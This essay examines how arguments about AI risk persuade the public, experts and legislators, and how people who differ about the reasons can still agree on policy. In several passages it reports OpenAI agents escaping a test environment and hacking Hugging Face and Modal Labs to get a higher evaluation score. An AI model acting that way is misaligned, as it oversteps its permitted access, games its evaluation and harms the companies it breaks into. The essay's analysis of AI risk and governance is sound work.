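In September 2024, AI Impacts published *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an early and informal test of arguments about AI. The group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. It asked each person how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of ten arguments or a control text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the first question again.

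In the main round, 65% of people gave the same probability as before, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%; initially, the mean was 24% and the median 11%.

The arguments that raised people's estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control. One was that AI will help people build catastrophic tools, which is close to the misuse uplift argument. The others were about the speed of AI and what people might do with much more power. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as the comparison with a second intelligent species, came next. Arguments that AI systems are "black boxes" or simply have large effects did poorly, and the argument that experts are worried did worst.

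Someone who thinks the misuse argument is easier to accept would expect roughly this order. But only about 45 people read each argument, so chance could have changed the order a good deal. The results for the control text are another reason for caution. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most "compelling" of the eleven texts, although it was among the three worst at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. A high rating in a message test may therefore show little more than that readers found the text pleasant.

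The argument from expert opinion may have done poorly because its text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. A reader of the post suggested that people who started with higher estimates moved towards that number. The median starting estimate was 11%, so many people started higher than 5%.

In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. In the later rounds without counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. An advocate who tests her argument without counterarguments will probably overestimate how well it will do in a legislature, where someone will answer it.

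How a question is asked also affects the answers. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice, and they gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1%". The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected more broadly to a different AI Impacts survey, one for AI researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined to take part because he thought that asking for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

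### An hour with the takeover argument

People seem to change their views more when they spend longer on the takeover argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares argued in a 13-minute talk at Harvard that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes drawing out the argument and raising objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

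The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved further partly because people chose from wide ranges. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

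So a long argument can persuade newcomers, at least if they have come to hear it. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the 180 people there are in the matched sample. They started with a median of 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may have raised their answers to please the speaker, who is one of the two people reporting the results.

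Respondents were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expects strict regulation could answer 70% and still think the actual risk is low. Nobody at Harvard heard a shorter argument, so the survey can't show whether the length of this one made it more or less persuasive.

### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners often care less about a person's estimate than about whether she will sign a petition or write to her representative. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages meant to prompt such action on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

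Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last. The misuse argument seems to have done better than the takeover argument, and the length of the text can't explain the difference. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how much any message persuades people or whether it gets them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy, communications and policy groups, and they argue for campaigning on everyday harms.

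The success of the jobs messages counts against the idea that people prefer arguments with few disputed premises, because the forecast that AI will cause lasting unemployment is heavily disputed. People probably responded to these messages because they have jobs, or children who will need them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people also avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to grasp, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI.

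Human extinction also came last in a British trial, but the themes above it were in a different order. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. It reports that environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58 and human extinction 14. If jobs can rank first in one country and well behind environmental harms in another, the ranking depends on more than the logic of the arguments.

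In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, concern about AI's current harms stayed high even after people read dramatic warnings about existential risk (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Advocates who mention extinction therefore may not lose much support for their arguments about misuse or other present dangers, though people who care about both problems may still have to choose between them when they sign a petition or vote.

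### When a forecast gets a precedent

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to messages about AI risk. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its claims about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

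Before the August groups, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to them.

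The new script didn't obviously have fewer premises, since it still went from present problems to AI threatening humanity. But there was now an example of one claim behind the takeover argument, that an AI system might escape its developers' control and do harm. The incident gives much less support to the later claim that such a system could defeat humanity, although a horrified listener may not separate the two claims.

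Engagious changed other parts of the script between July and August, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and openly admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. It also doesn't report the number of participants. Still, people in the July groups supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, and conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". An advocate with a popular measure may therefore not need to win the argument about takeover, or even present it.

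### What AI experts reject

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, most of them academics. Each read one of four texts and rated how convincing it was. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which Field included as a neutral baseline.

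Readers rated Russell's text highest, but Field found no statistically significant differences in how people reacted to the texts. The readings hardly changed anyone's beliefs. These results are weak evidence about misuse and takeover arguments. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, and the *Wired* article wasn't written to persuade anyone that misuse is dangerous.

The survey is more useful for showing which beliefs go together. One group of experts tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Another group tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Doubts about the takeover argument therefore seem to cluster,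 so softening a single premise will probably persuade few people in the tool group.

Field suspects that many sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the research. Among experts who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But worried people have more reason to read this research, and the sample included AI safety researchers, who are both worried and well read. Teaching the concepts to sceptics might therefore change fewer minds than these figures suggest.

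The experts agreed more widely on what to do than on the danger. Before the readings, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have held both views.

A much larger survey gives some idea of which worries AI researchers raise without prompting. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the survey, in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team coded 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6%, misuse in 9.9% and existential risk in 3.4%.

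In these figures, "malicious use" included use by profit-hungry companies and armed forces, and "misuse" included merely incorrect or inappropriate use. Karanam notes that few researchers described a specific case, so hardly any of the worries may have been about an amateur with a pathogen. The figures therefore don't show that three times as many researchers accept the misuse uplift argument as accept the takeover argument.

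The comparison also depends on how the team divided the answers. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding these to existential risk gives as much as 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Each person can also name only her greatest worry, and someone who accepts the whole takeover argument may still worry more about losing her job next year.

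### Which premises divide people

An advocate deciding which premises to drop needs to know which ones her opponents dispute. In their study of podcast guests, Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The researchers then used the models to look for the separate disputes behind each contradiction.

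| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of separate disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two thirds of the disputes. Guests stated many facts but seldom disputed them, and almost everyone agreed that extinction would be bad. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Optimists most often answered that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that people design AI systems and so needn't give them dangerous drives.

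Dropping a value judgement from an argument about existential risk will therefore win over few opponents. Forecasts are a better choice, since they cause more than twice their share of disputes. Switching to the misuse argument removes the forecast about AGI, but it may only replace one causal dispute with another, as it would with LeCun. (These are podcast guests, many of them experts, so the table may not describe the general public.)

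### What gets legislators' attention

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) report a field experiment in which they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%.

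*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024) reports an experiment in which legislators engaged as much with framings of AI policy about ethical harms as with those about economic competitiveness, whichever party they belonged to. This suggests that an advocate doesn't have to find the one argument that suits legislators. But the experiment measured clicks on links in an email, and a legislator can click on a story out of curiosity and then vote against the bill.

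Some legislators have responded to the takeover argument itself. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against using extinction to mobilise the public, but it also reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used catastrophic risk to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Nobody knows how many would have signed up after hearing about misuse instead, but the theme that does worst in a public message test can work in a private meeting, where the advocate can answer questions.

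### What else differs between the two arguments

Suppose a careful poll found that the misuse argument persuaded 60% of people and the takeover argument 40%. The number of disputed premises might explain the gap, but so might several other things.

- Precedent: terrorists and criminals have attacked people before, while nobody has seen an AI system take over a country. The August focus groups suggest that even one smaller example can make a large difference.
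- Culprits: a terrorist has a face and a motive, and people know what it means to catch and punish one. It is harder to say who would be to blame for a system that no one meant to be dangerous.
- Existing agencies: police forces, health agencies and suppliers of biological materials already deal with attackers, so a law against misuse can extend what they do. Controlling powerful AI systems may need institutions that don't exist yet.
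- The size of the harm: people may resist thinking about extinction, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, whatever the premises behind it.
- Political identity: in their test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. A different sample could widen or close the gap.

These are confounders, other differences that could produce the same result. With only two arguments to compare, asking more people wouldn't separate their effects, because everyone who hears the misuse argument gets the precedent, the culprit and the agencies with it.

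The confounders differ in how they bear on credibility. A precedent is evidence that something can happen, so past attacks are a reason to believe that misuse is a risk. Having a police force makes a measure easier to carry out but doesn't make the harm more likely. A frightening villain doesn't make the harm more likely either, and it doesn't make a measure easier to carry out.

### An experiment on premises alone

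To isolate the effect of an extra premise, researchers would have to add one to an argument without changing the culprit, the harm, the agency or the proposed measure. They can do this by presenting the same claim as an established fact in the short version and as a forecast that people have to accept in the long version. Setting the example in an invented country would avoid telling participants anything false about a real one.

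For example, four groups could each read a different text about attacks that shut down hospital computers. All four texts would end with a request that the health ministry pay for security testing.

| Who attacks | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals using AI | AI systems already help criminals shut down hospital computers | AI systems built within five years will help criminals do so |
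| An AI system acting on its own | AI systems have already shut down hospital computers against their developers' wishes | AI systems built within five years will do so |

Comparing the two columns would show the effect of the forecast, and comparing the two rows the effect of the culprit. But a danger five years away is also less urgent, so urgency would remain a confounder. The researchers could repeat the test with an extra premise that isn't about time. For instance, they could present the failure of the hospitals' defences as a known fact in one version and as only an expert's opinion in the other.

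Adding background that the argument doesn't need would keep the texts equally long. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is a useful model for the rest of the design. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles, and answered the questions again. The experiment varied whether the packets used humanlike language for AI systems, and included a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to check whether a single reading could produce a detectable change at all. Without a check like that, a null result could mean either that premises don't matter or only that nobody changes their mind after five minutes of reading. Half of each group should also see a counterargument, given how much difference counterarguments made to AI Impacts' results.

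The groups would have to be large. If 50% of people would support the measure after reading a short version and 40% would after reading the long version, researchers need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figure for the long version is 45%, they need nearly 1,600 per group. AI Impacts had about 45 readers per argument.

It would be most informative to ask people, before they read, whether they accept the forecast that only the long version needs. If people judge arguments by their premises, the long version should lose support mainly among those who reject the forecast. If it loses just as much support among those who accept the forecast, they are reacting to something else, such as the effort of following an extra step. If people who accept the forecast support the measure more after reading the long version than after reading the short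 one, the extra detail has made the story more convincing, as it did with the earthquake and the flood.

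## Drafting an agreement among people who disagree about the reasons

In Engagious' July focus groups, people supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future AI catastrophe. Legislators can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. An advocate could keep trying to persuade them all of the takeover argument, or she could write down the measure they already support and leave the argument out. Lawyers know a good deal about such agreements because courts could hardly work without them.

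### What judges leave out

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a landlord owes his tenant compensation for returning a deposit late. One thinks the law should hold people to their promises, a second thinks it should help the economy run well, and a third thinks it should protect the weaker party. They may never agree on this. But the lease gave the landlord 30 days, he took 60, and all three think he should pay. So they rule against him and write that he missed the deadline in the lease.

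In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how well-functioning legal systems rely on agreements in which people accept a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, but leave open which general principle justifies them. When judges disagree about an abstraction, such as what contract law is for, they move to something more particular on which they can agree, such as a date in a lease.

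Judges have practical reasons to work this way. They have many cases and little time, they sit with colleagues they didn't choose, and the parties need an answer. A narrow ruling is also easier for the loser to accept, because the landlord has to pay but isn't told that his whole view of property is wrong. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ deeply to show each other respect.

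Sunstein also admits that these agreements have limits. People can agree on an unjust result, and they may not notice if nobody examines the theory behind it. Judges who decide one case at a time can treat similar people differently without realising it. Sometimes only a wider principle will reveal the mistake, so he doesn't want to forbid judges from looking for one.

The political philosopher John Rawls described a different kind of agreement, called an overlapping consensus. Take the principle that the state should not force anyone to follow a religion. A devout believer may accept it because she thinks forced faith is worthless to God. An atheist may accept it because he thinks people should direct their own lives. Each has a moral reason for the principle that comes from their own wider view of life. Sunstein's judges, by contrast, may agree on a ruling without sharing any more general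 principle.

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. The consensus should survive a change in the balance of power, because neither side is waiting for a chance to abandon it. A list of signatures on an AI measure doesn't show which kind of agreement the signers have reached.

### From courts to AI policy

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using Sunstein's idea to help two groups of researchers work together. One group studies harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and intrusive surveillance, and the other worries about what much more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas thought people often exaggerate the differences between the groups, and that both would influence policy more by acting together.

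They supported this with examples from earlier technologies. In 2003, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology left people with a lasting, oversimplified picture of the field. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. A few chosen cases can't show that unity caused the better outcome, since the scientists may also have had a better argument or better luck.

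Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when two conditions hold: the underlying disagreement looks unlikely to be settled soon, and a shared practical problem needs urgent attention. They suggest four areas where the two groups could agree:

- Norms for publishing AI research that someone could misuse. Some researchers worry about criminals and disinformation, and others about developers one day openly releasing very advanced systems.
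- International rules on military AI, where people from both groups had already worked together for years.
- Protecting public debate from disinformation made with AI.
- Limits on technology that manipulates people's beliefs and choices. One group objects to what companies do with it now, and the other fears that a future government could use it to make its own values permanent.

Stix and Maas also list several dangers of such agreements. Because the parties haven't explored their disagreement, they may not know which future question will split them, so the agreement can break down without warning. Settling early on one policy can also end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. And if the drafting is careless, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development". Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the groups stop discussing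 their principles without getting a usable policy.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume AI policy is urgent and the disagreement is hard to resolve. Someone who rejects either assumption has less reason to want the agreement. An AGI sceptic who thinks another five years of evidence will settle the matter might reasonably prefer to wait.

### An agreement between rival forecasters

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor had been preparing with Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together.

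In July 2025, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft of the essay from his conversations with the others, and they rewrote it until everyone thought it represented their views. Looking for disagreement first was a good method, because people who set out to agree can stop as soon as they find wording everyone accepts.

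The essay has eleven points, which differ in kind.

| Point, in brief | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast that depends on a definition |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology | Follows largely from the definition |
| 3. AI systems will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Forecast |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Forecast |
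| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Loosely worded forecast |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Present fact and a measure |
| 7. Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems | Measure |
| 8. Developers should be transparent, and independent auditors should check their systems | Measure |
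| 9. Governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing | Measure |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Value judgement |
| 11. Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Conditional claim and a measure |

The essay defines strong AGI as AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Such systems can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. When an ordinary machine takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another. That would not work with strong AGI, which would be at least as good at the new task too. Someone who accepts the definition can hardly avoid concluding that the result would not be normal, however unlikely they think strong AGI is.

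The agreement on this point is still useful because it led Narayanan and Kapoor to state a condition under which they would be wrong. They accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They also doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think developing it would require a slow cycle of real-world feedback.

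The definition works less well for the forecast that AI will be normal until strong AGI arrives. According to a footnote, *AI 2027* expects AI to become less normal as it approaches strong AGI, and perhaps to stop being normal somewhat earlier. If AI systems in 2032 did most office work but still lagged behind the best people in a few professions, strong AGI as defined would not have arrived, yet *AI 2027* might no longer count AI as normal.

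The wording of the 2029 forecast also obscures a large disagreement. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon. All of them could accept that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029, because "probably" can mean 55% or 99%. But a legislator who thinks there is a 45% chance of strong AGI within three years should plan very differently from one who thinks the chance is 1%.

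The two camps often want the same measure for different reasons. The table compares their reasons for two of the measures.

| Measure | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep current AI systems from controlling critical systems on their own | Nobody can yet give enough assurance that a system is aligned or under control | Limits on what AI systems may do help to manage their effects, whether or not alignment succeeds |
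| Make companies disclose how fast their AI systems are improving | Automated AI research could cause an explosion in capabilities, and secrecy would prevent oversight of it | Real-world obstacles will probably prevent an explosion, but openness helps people oversee AI anyway |

These reasons suggest when the agreement might end. *AI 2027* might allow AI systems to make important decisions one day, if someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI systems to remain a human job. Both sides can support the ban now because it covers only current systems. If a company announced in 2030 that it had proved its system was aligned, they might disagree about whether the ban should still apply.

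Support for the disclosure measure looks less dependent on which forecast is right. If research speeds up dramatically, the argument for disclosure in *AI 2027* becomes stronger, and if nothing dramatic happens, Narayanan and Kapoor's reason still applies. This makes the measure close to a robust conclusion, although the two sides might still disagree about how much a company should have to reveal.

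### How the forecasts have fared

One of the essay's shared forecasts was that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, and in 2026 this has clearly happened. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July also broke into another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

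The same incident is some evidence against another forecast, that before strong AGI, AI will mostly function as a tool and won't be able to operate on its own for long periods. A defender could reply that "mostly" allows for exceptions, and that the agents were still pursuing a score on a test that people had given them. But the essay doesn't define a long period, so the two camps could keep disagreeing about whether the incident contradicts the forecast.

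The forecast about benchmarks covers the next few years, and nothing in 2026 counts against it. It is harder to judge the forecast that AI systems won't be able to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. Suppose a mathematician chooses a problem, an AI system finds the proof and another mathematician checks it. Some people would count that as an independent discovery and others wouldn't, and the essay doesn't settle which is right.

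The essay also says that none of its writers would be "that surprised" if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. This is easy to agree on because it forecasts so little that nobody would be wrong even if AI systems were booking flights perfectly by then.

### Three public statements

The joint essay had six authors, who could discuss every sentence. A public statement needs signatures from people who will never meet, so its organisers have to guess how much they can include before people refuse to sign. Three well-known statements about AI differ in how much they include.

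The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It omits how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is and what anyone should do about it, so people afraid of engineered viruses and people afraid of AI systems taking over could both sign it.

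The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fortune (2023) noted that many leading figures, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had not signed an earlier letter that called for a pause. Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. The new statement had even less detail, but it didn't mention a pause. Some people still found it too strong, and LeCun didn't sign.

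The Center wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts took the danger seriously. A vague sentence can do both, but it gives a legislator almost no help in writing a bill.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

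The call to action doesn't define superintelligence, and journalists supplied different definitions. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, described it as technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI vastly more capable than humans. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that the signatories wanted something much broader, a suspension of work on AGI, which it described as AI that can do many tasks better than people. Some products already on sale might meet that description, so a reader could think that 134,000 people want to stop the whole industry.

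People also disagreed about the word "prohibition". The Daily Beast quoted a supporter who said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His reading would allow a company with strong safety measures but no public support to continue, but the statement's wording would not. The signatories didn't say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

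"Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies. Its signatories, who work at AI companies, warn that those companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control. They point out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but don't ask anyone to use them yet.

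The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the drafters said about as much as they could without losing important signatories. He credits their decisions to ask for preparation instead of immediate action, to write "pace" instead of "pause", and to avoid spelling out how bad the danger might be. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the obvious absentee.

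The signatures are less impressive as a share of the workforce. According to one count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of publication, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures from that day, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324.

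Nate Soares criticised the letter clause by clause. He welcomed its clear warning about automated research, but thought ordinary readers would take "address emerging risks" to refer to AI systems that sometimes break out of a test, while many signatories meant AI systems that could replace humanity. He wanted the letter to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Thezvi liked Soares's version but thought many signatories would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it, and he defended the original phrase's ambiguity as deliberate.

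Thezvi is probably right about the signatories, but the ambiguity led news outlets to describe the letter in conflicting ways. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* said the letter didn't call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, came closest to the text, describing a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

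By September the phrase had another use. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, and said coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to do so. The employees had asked the government to prepare an option because they thought no company could slow down alone, whereas the lawmakers were telling the companies to act themselves. Both groups can say they support pacing the frontier, but they disagree about who has to act and when.

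Predd, Baker and colleagues look for agreement at a more general level in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper from March 2026. They argue that humanity needs two things to gain the benefits of AI, and that each depends on the other. One is a society in which people live alongside AI systems and keep meaningful control over their own lives. The other is enough stability between rival powers to build such a society.

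Both aims are hard to object to. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices. People need the abstract kind to write a constitution, but living under it requires agreement on practices. The two aims in the RAND paper could likewise start a negotiation. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept them and ask for better auditing, while Soares could accept them and ask for a ban. Predd and colleagues want their aims to lead to concrete strategies, and the parties will find out whether they agree when they discuss those strategies.

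### Writing the text

The successes and failures of these agreements suggest four steps for someone drafting a new one.

1. Agree on the act before the principle.
2. Define the disputed terms, or remove them.
3. Record each party's reasons separately.
4. Set a date or an event for review.

An AGI sceptic who worries about crime and an advocate of the takeover argument could both support the law from the earlier argument by cases, which requires AI developers to report serious incidents. If they begin by discussing why AI is dangerous, they may never get to drafting the law. They should begin with who must do what, and by when. A first draft might be: "A company whose AI system enters a computer without permission must tell the national cybersecurity agency within three days."

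They can then test the draft on particular cases. It clearly covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It doesn't require the company to report an agent that tries to break in and fails, which will bother the advocate, because failed attempts are the early warnings she wants. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on his own machine and uses it to rob a bank, it is unclear whether the model is still the company's system. The sceptic will care more about this case. They both supported "incident reporting", but they learn from trying these cases that they wanted different incidents reported.

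Stating what would count as breaking the agreement is the best protection against vagueness. If the parties can't do that, they have agreed on words but not on what the words require. Stix and Maas give the example of a certification scheme with named safety tests. An inspector can check whether a product has passed a test, but not whether its developer has been "responsible".

Defining terms prevents some rival readings, and the joint essay shows that it can be worthwhile. But a definition can also shift the dispute to another question, as it did with AI that is no longer normal but not yet strong AGI. Removing the term is often better. The reporting law doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so nobody has to agree on what they are. The drafters still need to define "enters" and "without permission", but people with opposite views of AI can do that without much difficulty.

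Next, each party should write down why it supports the measure and what would change its mind. "Pacing the Frontier" has something like this, because 70 of the people on the list that akrolsmir copied left public comments. Thezvi quotes three OpenAI employees with very different views. Leo Gao thinks humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Dean Ball doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks having no plan would be negligent. The third, who goes by viemccoy, opposes stopping. If the government built the tools and someone proposed using them, these three would probably not all vote the same way, and anyone who had read their comments would know this in advance.

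The reasons belong in an appendix, not in the text of the measure. If the reporting law began "Because AI may cause human extinction", the sceptic couldn't vote for it. An appendix has a drawback too, since an opponent can quote one supporter's reasons to embarrass another. But it keeps the underlying discussion going, which Stix and Maas feared an early agreement might end. (It will also help anyone who later wants to know whether so much agreement is evidence of anything.)

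An agreement can also fail because the facts change. Suppose two years after the law passes, every report has been about criminals. The sceptic is satisfied, but the advocate thinks the law is missing what matters inside the laboratories. Or suppose AI systems start breaking out of tests every week. The advocate now wants much stronger rules, and the sceptic has to decide whether he still doubts the takeover argument. Either way, the text no longer reflects what both of them want, and without a review they may spend years arguing about what they originally meant.

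A fixed date is the simplest trigger for a review. The law could expire after three years unless the legislature renews it, so that nobody has to prove that circumstances have changed. But AI can change a great deal in three years, so it makes sense to also name an event that would bring the review forward. For example, the parties could meet again if AI systems begin to do most of a company's research without human direction. The joint essay's authors are already trying to develop measurements that would show which of their two futures is arriving, and a good measurement could serve as the trigger.

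An event only works as a trigger if people find out it has happened. A company would be the first to know if AI systems were doing most of its research, and it might not want to announce this if that could lead to stricter rules. The agreement therefore has to name somebody outside the company who can check. The two camps in the joint essay should be able to accept this, since they already agree that independent auditors should regularly examine the most advanced systems.

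## Deciding whether agreement is evidence

Advocates of AI regulation like to report that even a well-known sceptic accepts their argument. A legislator who hears this learns something about the sceptic, but whether it is also evidence about AI depends on how likely he would have been to accept the argument if its conclusion were false.

### What one sceptic's assent is worth

Suppose the legislator thinks a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false. She knows that the sceptic accepts 60% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones (these percentages are illustrative). Given 100 of each, he would accept 60 true claims and 20 false ones, so three quarters of the claims he accepts are true. When he accepts this one, her credence should therefore rise from 50% to 75%.

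The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after his assent = odds before × P(he assents if the claim is true) / P(he assents if it is false)

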